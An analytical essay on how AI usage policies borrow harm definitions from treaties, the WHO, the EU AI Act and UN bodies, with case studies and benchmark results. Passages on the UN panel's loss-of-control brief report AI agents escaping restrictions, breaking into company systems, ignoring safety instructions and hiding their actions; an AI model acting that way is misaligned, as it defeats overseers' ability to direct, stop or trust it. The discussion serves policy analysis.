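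- technologies whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not build. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior Google executives, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The revised principles still mention international law and human rights as standards for Google's oversight, but no longer use them to limit what the company will build.

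Each change benefited the company that made it, but the timing does not prove that either company acted to win a particular contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that keeping such a limit can be expensive.

### US rules on "woke AI" and Chinese rules on dissent

Governments can also put their own definitions into company policies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order's main example of a harmful ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, in which it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

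The order responded to a real failure. In 2024 Google's image generator depicted Vikings and popes as the wrong race or sex, apparently because Google had tuned it to show diverse people. But neutrality is hard to define. If an employer asks whether its interviewers might be treating Black applicants unfairly, a useful answer may well mention unconscious bias, and a developer can't be sure whether an official would call it ideological. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) find that ways of achieving and verifying the required objectivity remain poorly defined.

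The order covers only models that the government buys, and developers can meet part of it by disclosing documents such as their system prompts or model specifications. A developer could sell the government a separate version, but it may prefer to train one model that satisfies every customer, in which case the order would also affect the public. In the accompanying AI Action Plan, the government went further on harm categories and told the US standards agency, NIST, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for AI risks.

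China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which apply to services for the public, treat political dissent as a safety risk. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same sentence covers terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity.

The February 2024 guidance with the 31 risks turned these prohibitions into tests. The first of its five groups covers violations of core socialist values, while others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A provider must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those in a test. It must also keep 500 that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. To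 pass, a model therefore has to discuss politics in an acceptable way rather than avoid the subject altogether.

These rules are precise and testable, which is what companies often say they want from international bodies, but the precision makes the censorship more effective. A company comparing policies should therefore be careful about counting the harms they cover. AIR 2024 found that DeepSeek's policies covered the most categories, but it treats the enforcement of some of them, such as "subverting state power", as censorship.

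### Votes, expert committees, competing sources and exit

Publishing votes did some good. The records on the defamation of religions resolutions showed opponents that the majorities were shrinking and which governments they still had to persuade. The cannabis record shows companies that a classification was decided by two votes. But voting took 12 years to correct the defamation resolutions, and the Security Council's committee, where one state can quietly block a name, publishes no comparable record.

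Expert committees helped most when they published their reasons. Anyone who disagreed with the Commission could still consult the drugs committee's findings on cannabis, including those behind the recommendations that states rejected. The gaming experts had conflict-of-interest rules, which probably helped them resist the industry, but critics could not follow their reasoning and so could not rule out pressure from governments.

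The most effective protection against political capture was a competing source of definitions. Democracies already had the Budapest Convention, so they could refuse the offences Russia proposed without giving up international cooperation on cybercrime. The covenant gave opponents of the defamation resolutions a stronger text to cite. GIFCT's members filled the gaps in the UN list by adding their own criteria. Companies' own definitions have fewer protections, because no outsider votes on them and no independent committee has to publish reasons for a deletion.

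Opting out of a definition has a mixed record. In 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions about subjects that China censors, which it could do only because DeepSeek had released the weights. People in China who rely on approved services can't opt out so easily. States can also opt out of good definitions, as Qatar did when it rejected the articles on child abuse material.

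A company that borrows a definition can limit its exposure to political capture by citing the version adopted on a particular date. For example, it could adopt the cybercrime convention's 2024 definition of illegal access and review any later protocol before accepting its additions. Then, even if Russia and China won every vote on the protocol, the company's model would still refuse the same requests. The disadvantage is that good amendments would have to wait for the same review.

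## How fast each source can define a new harm

A company that cites a dated version of a definition can decide when to accept changes, but someone has to write the definition first. That has taken from three weeks to 29 years. The times in the table run from the event or meeting that put a subject on the agenda to the date when a company could have used the definition.

| Subject | Start | Usable category | Time taken |
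|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | First UN expert meeting, May 2014 | None; states aim for a text by 2028 | 12½ years so far |
| A new edition of the WHO's disease classification | Tenth edition adopted, May 1990 | Eleventh edition adopted, May 2019 | 29 years |
| Gaming disorder | First WHO expert meeting, 2014 | Included in the eleventh edition, May 2019 | About 5 years |
| Novichok nerve agents | Salisbury attack, March 2018 | Added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, November 2019 | 20 months |
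| Covid-19 as a disease | First reports reach the WHO, 31 December 2019 | Emergency code, 31 January 2020 | 1 month |
| Airborne spread of Covid-19 | Scientists' open letter, July 2020 | WHO calls the virus airborne, December 2021 | 17 months |
| Malware written with AI | Anthropic's threat report, March 2025 | New section of its usage policy, September 2025 | 6 months |
| AI sexual images of real people | Grok episode, late December 2025 | xAI's new limits, 14 January 2026; EU ban, 2 December 2026 | 3 weeks; 11 months |
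| Loss of control over AI agents | Incident at OpenAI, May to July 2026 | UN panel's definition, 21 September 2026 | 2 to 4 months |

The starting dates make the institutions look faster than they would if the count began with earlier warnings. Two Russian chemists revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, and people had been using AI to make fake pornography of celebrities since 2017. Counting from those warnings, states took 27 years to list the nerve agents and the EU took nine years to ban the images.

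### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, set up a formal expert group in 2016 and agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

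The convention's review conference in Geneva that November was the best chance to start negotiating one. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed doing so. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that about 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

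*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that supports a treaty, describes how the wording changed during the last night of talks. Supporters first asked for a protocol, which would be binding. They then offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and at about 2 a.m. they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

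The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and states will then decide whether it should be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

A lack of definitions did not delay the talks. UN guidance already describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and an AI company could use that wording in a contract now. But the wording would leave the hardest cases open, such as drones that pick their own targets within limits a commander has set, because it is unclear whether setting those limits counts as human intervention.

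States can move much faster if they stop requiring consensus. In October 1996, after the same convention had produced weak rules on landmines, Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban outside it. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Farge reports that some observers and former officers want states to consider a similar route for autonomous weapons. A company could borrow a clear definition from such a treaty, but it would probably have to defend that definition to military customers whose governments had rejected it.

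### Lists and general definitions

In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. No Novichok was then on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, the three lists of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors monitor. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of the agents. Russia objected and made its own proposal. In November 2019 the members adopted both proposals by consensus, the first additions to the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997. The changes came into force in June 2020.

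The 20-month delay mattered less than it might have, because the convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical intended for a purpose the treaty does not permit, whether or not its schedules list the chemical. The Salisbury poison was therefore a chemical weapon from the day somebody made it for such a purpose. A company that had adopted only the schedules in 2017 would have had a gap until the amendment, while one that had adopted the general definition would have needed no update.

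Even the updated lists were out of date almost immediately. After someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, the organisation that enforces the convention found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the lists. A classifier that looked for listed chemicals by name could have missed it. Lists are still useful for testing a model, because an evaluator can check every entry, but the prohibition should rest on the general definition.

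The WHO's classification of diseases is slow in a different way, because its editions can be decades apart. The World Health Assembly adopted the tenth edition in 1990 and the eleventh in 2019, and the eleventh took effect in January 2022. A company that relied on the next edition to define emotional dependence on chatbots might have to wait until the 2040s.

The WHO can act faster than the 29 years between editions of its disease classification suggest. It publishes smaller updates between editions, and the tenth edition reserved a block of codes for new diseases and emergencies. The WHO used one of these codes for the new coronavirus on 31 January 2020, a month after the first reports and before the disease was named Covid-19. The code could be provisional because hospitals needed a common way to count cases, which they could do before anyone knew much about the illness.

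Keeping each edition in use for a long time also helps researchers compare figures across years. If the definition of a suicide attempt changed while chatbots were becoming popular, a researcher could not easily tell whether a rise in recorded attempts reflected more attempts or the new definition. A company that compares its own self-harm figures from year to year has the same reason to keep its definitions fixed.

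### YouTube's Covid rule

YouTube turned the WHO's advice on Covid-19 into a rule while the WHO was still learning about the disease. In April 2020 its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, told CNN that anything contradicting WHO recommendations would break YouTube's policy. The written policy, dated 20 May 2020, barred medical misinformation that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities on Covid-19 treatment, prevention, diagnosis or transmission.

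On 28 March 2020, the WHO posted on Twitter that Covid was "NOT airborne" and spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech. In early July, 239 scientists published an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO replied within days that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In April 2021, it accepted in its public advice that people could catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, particles small enough to float. It did not use the word "airborne" in that advice until 23 December 2021.

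A ventilation engineer who posted a video in June 2020 urging restaurants to open their windows because the virus hung in the air would have contradicted the WHO. Under the wording of YouTube's policy, the video could have been removed. There is little public evidence that YouTube removed videos for this claim, so the policy may have done little actual harm. But it gave reviewers no reason to keep a video that made a correct claim before the WHO accepted it.

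The two authorities in the policy could also disagree. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth masks for the public on 3 April 2020, but the WHO did not do so until 5 June. An American doctor who told all her viewers in May to wear masks in shops was following the CDC's advice but departing from the WHO's.

The rule also did some good. YouTube said in August 2021 that it had removed more than a million videos with dangerous information about the coronavirus, such as false cures and claims that the pandemic was a hoax. Many of those videos would also have broken a rule against medical advice likely to cause serious injury. Enforcing that rule would still have required medical evidence, including the WHO's, but disagreeing with the WHO would not in itself have counted as a harm.

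This case would have been worse if YouTube had cited a dated version of the WHO's advice, because it would have gone on enforcing the March 2020 position after the WHO had abandoned it. Citing dated versions of international texts is still a sensible precaution against political capture. A definition of genocide can stay fixed for decades because it settles what a word means, but how a virus spreads is a question of fact, and the answer changes as evidence comes in. A company should therefore treat an agency's factual advice as evidence and keep it out of the definition of the harm.

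YouTube was slow to withdraw the rule. The WHO declared the global emergency over on 5 May 2023. That August, YouTube moved its Covid rules into a general policy on medical misinformation, which still relied on health authorities. It retired the last of the separate Covid rules in December 2024. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that creators would have a chance to return if YouTube had terminated their channels under Covid and election rules no longer in force. On 9 October YouTube began a pilot in which terminated creators could apply for a new channel, though without their old subscribers.

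Someone who lost a channel in the summer of 2020 had therefore waited more than five years. The committee's Republican majority had been investigating whether the Biden administration pressed companies to remove posts, and Alphabet may have been responding to pressure from that investigation more than to anything about the virus. The reinstatements therefore do not prove that the original decisions were wrong.

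### From Grok to the EU ban

In late December 2025 users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some of them of children. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Indonesia and Malaysia had already cut off access to Grok.

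xAI did not lack a category for these images. Its usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, and OpenAI's policy of October 2025 named non-consensual intimate content. xAI's failure was in enforcement. Better wording from the UN would not have helped if nobody had trained the model or set its filters to follow it. The nearest UN text would have been a poor choice anyway, since the cybercrime convention probably leaves out fake nudes.

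The EU's response took 11 months, which is quick for legislation. Lawmakers were able to add a ban on "nudification" to changes to the AI Act that the European Commission had already proposed for other reasons in November 2025. The amended Act came into force on 27 July 2026. The ban applies from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

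The new AI Act text, quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, prohibits selling or using an AI system that produces realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, developers of general image tools can comply by adding adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection.

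The statute is more precise than the company rules, but it may be narrower in one respect. Many of the images that caused the outcry showed women in bikinis or underwear, and a picture like that does not obviously depict a woman's intimate parts. X's announcement in January specifically covered bikinis. A company that replaced its rule with the EU's wording could allow some of the pictures that led to the ban. It would do better to adopt the EU's requirement of explicit consent and keep its own, broader description of the image.

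X's limits came more than ten months before the ban, but they applied to only one company, which could lift them at any time. The ban applies to every developer that sells in the EU, including those that would never have written such a rule themselves, such as makers of apps whose only purpose is to undress people in images.

### The UN Scientific Panel on AI

The UN recently gained a way to define AI harms almost as fast as companies do. On 26 August 2025, governments in the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel is to report every year and can issue shorter briefs when it thinks them necessary. Its work has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and may not cover military uses.

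The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*) and published its first report on 1 July. The central warning of this *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep up with the growth in AI's abilities. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to justify a measure, but waiting for firm proof could cost them the chance to prevent the harm. The report also says that developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that they set these thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

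Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously.

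In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicted with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Neglect of basic cybersecurity was part of the cause, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. People did stop the agents, but the panel does not take this as assurance that they could stop more capable ones. The paper does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It reviews practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options and makes no recommendations.

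The definition gives companies something the older treaties lack, but companies would still have to decide what "reliably" means. An agent that ignores one stop command in 10,000 might be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for running a power station. Because the definition describes a condition rather than an act, it is more useful for testing models than for telling users what they may do.

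The panel could publish this quickly because no government has to approve its findings. It also relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. If a company kept a similar incident secret, the panel might have nothing to assess.

Critics think the speed has led to a wrong diagnosis. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system did what its designers set it up to do, because they gave it a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules. On this view, calling the result a loss of control shifts blame from the company to the model, and ordinary corporate liability would be enough reason to act. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the first report's definition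 of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. He expects policies that rely on the report to repeat the omission.

The criticism is partly unfair to the brief, which mentions neglected security practices and attributes agents' behaviour to companies' choices about training and access. But borrowing the definition is risky, because a company could adopt "loss of control" as a category, test its models for it, and still have no rule about its own careless security.

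### Assessment without the power to prohibit

The panel's work can replace a treaty for some purposes. Developers can use its definition in their tests without anyone's permission, and if several did, outsiders could compare their results. A shared definition solves the part of the problem caused by people using different words for the same thing.

The panel does not help with the part of the problem that comes from competition. Suppose one developer withdraws any agent that ignores a stop command more than once in 10,000 trials, and a rival sells one that ignores it once in 100. The panel can describe the difference, but it can't make the rival withdraw its product. The careful developer may then lose customers and relax its rule. Only a government, or several acting together, can prevent that.

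Climate policy gives a rough idea of how much scientific assessment can speed up agreement. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and states adopted a framework convention two years later. They did not agree on binding emissions targets until 1997, and the United States never ratified them. Shared evidence helped states a good deal in agreeing that there was a problem, but much less in agreeing who should pay to solve it. The talks on autonomous weapons suggest a similar limit. After 12 years of expert meetings, Russia and the United States opposed a treaty for reasons other than the lack of a scientific report.

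### Harmful delay and useful stability

Being slow to define a new harm does little damage if a broader definition already covers it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general definition covered Novichoks before anyone listed them, and the 1948 definition of genocide still applies when the perpetrators use a chatbot to plan it. When the wording rarely changes, courts can build up decisions on it and reviewers can learn how to apply it. Governments also can't easily change such a text to suit themselves.

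Delay is harmful when there is no broader rule, or when people are relying on a mistaken one. While the WHO hesitated over airborne spread, many schools and offices disinfected surfaces with money that would have been better spent on ventilation. Governments disagree about whether a broader rule already covers autonomous weapons. Russia contends that the existing laws of war are sufficient, but most of the governments in Geneva replied that those laws were not designed for machines that choose targets.

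Companies can fill such a gap with a provisional definition, as the WHO did with its emergency code. A company worried about emotional dependence on chatbots could publish a category now, label it provisional, and set a date to review it against whatever evidence or international definition exists by then. The category would lapse if nobody could justify it on that date. YouTube's Covid rule had no review date, and parts of it stayed in force for 19 months after the emergency ended.

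## Whether human rights tests produce usable rules

The Article 19 test dates from 1966, so companies can already use it. Its critics object that two careful people can apply it to the same text and reach opposite results. A company that adopts such a test still has to write its own rule, and can then present that rule as human rights law.

### Where the law runs out

The legal scholar douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, asks whether consulting human rights law would ever lead a platform's lawyer to adopt a policy they would not have chosen anyway. In the clearest cases it would not, because Facebook's staff, for example, already know that inciting genocide is wrong. Platforms need outside guidance most where reasonable people disagree, but governments and courts tend to disagree there too.

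One such case is whether a platform may scan posts before they appear. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that European law allows such filters and may sometimes require them. The American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty, generally forbids censorship in advance. Dvoskin (2019), in *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation*, concludes that Article 19 is compatible with both approaches. Article 19 would give no clearer guidance to an AI company that runs a classifier over each answer before the user sees it.

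Human rights law also gives little guidance on the ordinary content that takes up most of a platform's time. In douek's example, Facebook took down 35.7 million items for adult nudity between April and June 2020. A government would struggle to justify such a wide ban under Article 19, but a platform that had to carry all the nudity, spam and bullying its users posted could become unusable. Companies clearly have some legitimate interest in shaping their products, but the treaties contain no rule for how much that interest should count. An AI company that bans erotic chats because it sells mainly to offices has the same problem.

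A company can also get credit for doing very little if the test is loose. Facebook said that it based its rules on human rights standards, but researchers who observed its rule-writing did not see staff refer to any particular human rights norm. Facebook also commissioned assessments of how it affected rights in developing countries. According to douek, the first four together were shorter and less thorough than its civil rights audit in the United States, and mostly recommended ordinary precautions.

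Even so, Douek thinks the test's questions are worth asking, because a company that has to state its aim, alternatives and reasons gives critics something to examine. Courts in many countries ask similar questions when they review their own governments' laws, so a company could get this benefit without citing the UN. The ICCPR adds most when a government demands censorship. It is much easier to judge whether Thailand breaks the treaty by punishing insults to its king than to decide what a company's own rule on insults should be.

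### Adapting the law for companies

Susan Benesch, who founded a research group called the Dangerous Speech Project, had already proposed a partial solution in 2020. In *But Facebook's Not a Country*, Benesch agrees that companies can't use the law as it stands, because states wrote it for themselves. The article therefore goes through the five aims in Article 19 and works out which of them a company may rely on:

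| Aim | Benesch's reading for companies |
|---|---|
| National security | Not available, because only a state can judge it; a company should obey legitimate orders and resist spurious ones |
| Public order | Available only against severe disruption, such as mass violence |
| Public health | Available, and the largest opportunity to protect the public |
| Public morals | Available, with rules that vary by place and advice from local councils independent of government |
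| Rights and reputations of others | Available, but in need of narrowing, because it could justify a ban on almost anything, including all insults |

On this reading, the company would justify a ban on nerve agent recipes as a way to protect lives, and would not have to decide what national security requires.

Benesch also argues that the requirement of clarity means companies should publish the detailed instructions they give their moderators. Facebook's public rules once banned hate speech against women and Black people, while its internal rules made an exception for "subsets" such as female drivers. Users could not have learned of this exception from the public rules. Companies object that people would exploit the details, but Benesch answers that determined users can find the limits anyway by testing different posts. This answer is good for hate speech but weaker for biological weapons,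 where the details of a classifier could save an attacker a lot of testing.

To meet the necessity requirement, a company has to collect evidence. If it deletes posts, it should find out whether deletion reduces the harm and whether a milder measure, such as showing the posts to fewer people, would work as well.

These adaptations make the law considerably more usable, but other experts would adapt it differently. Kaye, the former Special Rapporteur, wrote in 2019 that companies are not in a position to assess threats to public order, but Benesch would let them act against mass violence. Benesch sees the most promise in public health, while douek doubts that platforms are competent to judge it, citing the conflicting official advice during the pandemic.

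The treaties also conflict with one another. The UN's 1965 convention on racial discrimination requires states to punish all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority, while Article 20(2) of the ICCPR covers only hatred that amounts to incitement. An essay that calls one race more intelligent than another, without calling for any action, could fall under the first but not the second. Benesch sensibly follows the ICCPR, partly because the UN Guiding Principles include it among the texts that companies should respect, but a company still has to choose which treaty to follow.

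### The Oversight Board and the Rabat threshold

Courts make vague laws more predictable by deciding cases and following their earlier decisions. Shortly before Facebook's Oversight Board started work, Benesch suggested that it could improve the company's rules. A BSR review in 2019 had advised the Board to adopt a clear method for cases where rights conflict. Precedents would help only if the Board treated similar posts alike, and Article 19 can't guarantee that. The Board could ask the same three questions about two similar posts and give free expression more weight for one than for the other.

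Dvoskin (2023) argues in *Expert Governance of Online Speech* that scholars, UN bodies and the Board portray human rights law as objective, and that this shifts power to experts while appearing to give it to the public. This objection has force whenever a decision presents one of several possible readings as what the law requires. A board could largely answer the objection by stating which other readings it considered and why it rejected them.

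For incitement, the six factors of the Rabat Plan of Action give human rights lawyers a more detailed tool than Article 19. A Facebook post from Sri Lanka shows how the factors work. In March 2018, rioters there burned down Muslim businesses and places of worship. During the riots, according to a research centre in Colombo, someone posted that Muslims were dogs and that people should kill all of them, even children. A user reported the post, and six days later Facebook replied that it did not break the company's rules.

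| Rabat factor | The Sri Lankan post | Difficulty for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Anti-Muslim riots were under way | Reviewers need to know the country |
| Speaker | Depends on the author's influence | Easy to check for a politician, harder for a local figure |
| Intent | The text openly calls for killing | People who share a post may not have the author's intent |
| Content and form | A direct call to violence that compares people to animals | Reviewers need to read the language |
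| Extent | A post on a social network | A platform can count the viewers |
| Likelihood and imminence | High, because attacks were already happening | By the time violence is imminent, removal may be too late |

The test gives a clear answer here, since nearly every factor points to incitement. Facebook's mistake therefore can't be blamed on vague international law.

Suppose a shopkeeper with 20 followers had urged them that same week to stop buying from Muslim shops. The context is just as dangerous, and Article 20(2) covers incitement to discrimination as well as violence. But the audience is tiny, and the shopkeeper may only want more customers. The Rabat Plan doesn't specify how much each factor should count, so one reviewer could reasonably remove the post and another leave it up.

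Benesch thinks the test is promising but needs changes for use online, mainly because of the problems with intent and imminence. The test is also difficult to apply there partly because its threshold is for criminal punishment. Hiding a post for a week does much less to its author than a prison sentence, so a company could reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court. The Rabat Plan's definitions are also hard to apply to chatbots, because they describe advocacy as requiring an intention to promote hatred publicly, and only the user sees a chatbot's answer until the user publishes it.

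### A persuasive post against vaccination

Anthropic's rule on health information is a fair test of Article 19, because public health is one of the listed aims and the evidence on vaccines is unusually good. The 2025 version barred false or misleading health information, and the current policy also bans misleading health claims. Suppose a mother asks Claude for a persuasive Facebook post urging other parents to refuse the measles vaccine. She could have at least three posts in mind:

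- One says that the vaccine causes autism, which large studies have found to be false.
- One describes real but rare side effects, such as seizures brought on by fever, and leaves out the much greater dangers of measles.
- One argues that parents, and not the government, should decide what goes into their children's bodies.

The 2025 rule is clear enough about the first post. It probably doesn't cover the third, which gives an opinion about authority and makes no medical claim. The second is harder to judge because every sentence in it could be true, yet a reader would come away with a wrong idea of the risks. The rule didn't specify whether "misleading" includes omissions, which almost all persuasive writing contains. Calvet-Bademunt's criteria for disinformation rules would require Anthropic to define the term.

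The rule has a legitimate aim, because children die of measles. douek's doubts about companies' medical competence carry less weight here than they did for YouTube's Covid-19 rule. Doctors have studied the measles vaccine for decades, so Anthropic would not be taking sides in an unsettled dispute.

People are most likely to disagree about necessity. A lawyer who worries mainly about outbreaks would have Claude refuse the first two posts, because a warning in the chat doesn't reach the parents who read the post. A lawyer who worries mainly about free expression would have Claude write the second post and tell the mother what it omits. This lawyer would point out that the mother could write it herself in ten minutes and that Facebook can still label it. Both would need to know whether users give up after a refusal or go to another chatbot.

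Claude should probably write the third post, decline to claim that the vaccine causes autism, and write the second post only if it includes the risks of measles. But Article 19 doesn't prove the second lawyer wrong. The test has been useful in narrowing the dispute to one type of post and identifying evidence that would help settle it, but it hasn't produced a rule.

The private setting changes the analysis. A platform judges a post that already exists, and it can see how far the post spreads, label it for every reader and remove it later. Claude sees only a request, and can't withdraw the text once the mother has copied it. To find out whether she published it, Anthropic would have to track what she does elsewhere, which would intrude on her privacy.

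On the other hand, no other parent has read anything yet. Claude can also ask what worries her and answer it, which a content moderator normally can't do. Article 19 protects people and not models, so the freedom at stake is hers, and it includes her right to look for information. If she wanted the best arguments against the vaccine to help her decide about her own child, a refusal would be very hard to justify. Claude could set out the arguments with the evidence on each, and she would probably be better informed.

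### The cost of a broad rule

A company must apply its rule to millions of conversations, where a vague word such as "misleading" leads to many errors. In an invented example, users have 10 million conversations with a model, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier trained on a broad rule catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. One trained on a narrow rule catches only 80% of the harmful conversations but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones.

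| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 990 | 800 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 200 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | 99,990 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1% | About 7% |

The broad rule catches 190 more harmful conversations and flags about 90,000 more innocent ones, or roughly 474 for each additional harmful one. Most flags are wrong under both rules because harmful conversations are rare.

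Human rights law usually considers one speaker and one restriction at a time. douek argues that this approach works poorly for online speech, because the volume makes mistakes inevitable and the choice is which kind to prefer. Having a person review each flagged conversation would not remove that choice. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 8,400 hours under the broad rule and about 900 under the narrow one.

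Article 19 does not specify whether 474 false alarms are too many. Most people would accept that many to catch serious attempts to make nerve gas, but probably not to catch requests for anti-vaccine posts, especially if the flagged users lost their accounts.

Proportionality is more helpful in deciding how to respond to a flag. A company could add medical evidence to its answer when the broad classifier flags a request, and refuse only when the narrow one does. The added evidence would take a few seconds of an innocent user's time. The company could reserve account bans for cases that a person has reviewed. This would let it catch more harm without treating 100,000 innocent users as offenders.

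### How consistently models apply rights

Companies increasingly leave such judgements to trained models and auto-raters. A vague test might still be usable if models applied it consistently.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven models would endorse government restrictions on 24 rights in the Universal Declaration. They had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios, each restricting one right. The restrictions were either minor or severe, and took place in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. The researchers translated the scenarios from English into seven other languages, for a total of 1,152. GPT-4.1 scored the models' written answers from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement).

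Most models accepted restrictions noticeably more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 varied the most by language, with an average score of 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. All the models accepted restrictions on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than restrictions on civil and political rights. They also accepted restrictions more readily after a natural disaster than during civil unrest.

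Some of this variation may be correct. A government may close flooded roads even though that limits freedom of movement. The scores also measure approval, not legal accuracy. The differences between languages are harder to defend because each scenario was meant to be the same in every language, although machine translation may have changed some scenarios.

Giving a model a role can also change its answers. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to defend government authority, its average rose from 2.27 to nearly 5. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. This matters for usage policies because businesses that build on a model write instructions of this kind. A developer can't assume that a model that respects a right by default will still do so inside a customer's product.

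The scoring was fairly rough. Two people who marked 100 of the answers gave the same score to only 56% of them, though their scores were within one point on 95%. Samway and colleagues queried the models between June and October 2025, so the results do not cover the newest ones.

*UDHRBench*, published in October 2026, put 1,124 harder questions to four models and labelled the 4,496 answers by hand. It judged that 42.1% of Grok's answers conflicted with the Universal Declaration, compared with 35.8% for Gemini, 11.2% for ChatGPT and 10.2% for Fanar, a Qatari model. Fanar's rate is somewhat flattering because another 12.5% of its answers were refusals or otherwise impossible to assess. The questions were designed to stress the models, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

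The two people who wrote the questions also labelled the answers, and some of their labels are debatable. One question was whether the authorities could detain someone who had made credible public threats to kill but had not yet been violent. Grok and Gemini answered yes and suggested judicial oversight. The labellers marked both answers as violations because, they said, Article 9 of the Declaration explicitly prohibits detention based on what a person might do. But Article 9 prohibits "arbitrary" arrest and detention, and a credible threat to kill is itself a crime in many countries. A human rights lawyer could easily defend the models' answer.

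Models from the same four families, though not always the same versions, then judged the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the Gemini and Grok judges agreed well with the human labellers on cases the labellers had found clear. The judges were much less consistent with one another on 711 borderline answers, which combined respect for a right with support for something that undermined it. With the same instructions, GPT-4o-mini called 62.3% of these answers violations, while the Fanar judge accepted 90.8% of them. Giving the judges examples narrowed the gap but did not change their order from strictest to most lenient.

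A company that used an auto-rater to apply human rights law would therefore set a threshold by choosing a model. It would do better to give the auto-rater narrower questions, such as whether a post says that vaccines cause autism, and to compare the answers with human labels in every language the company serves.

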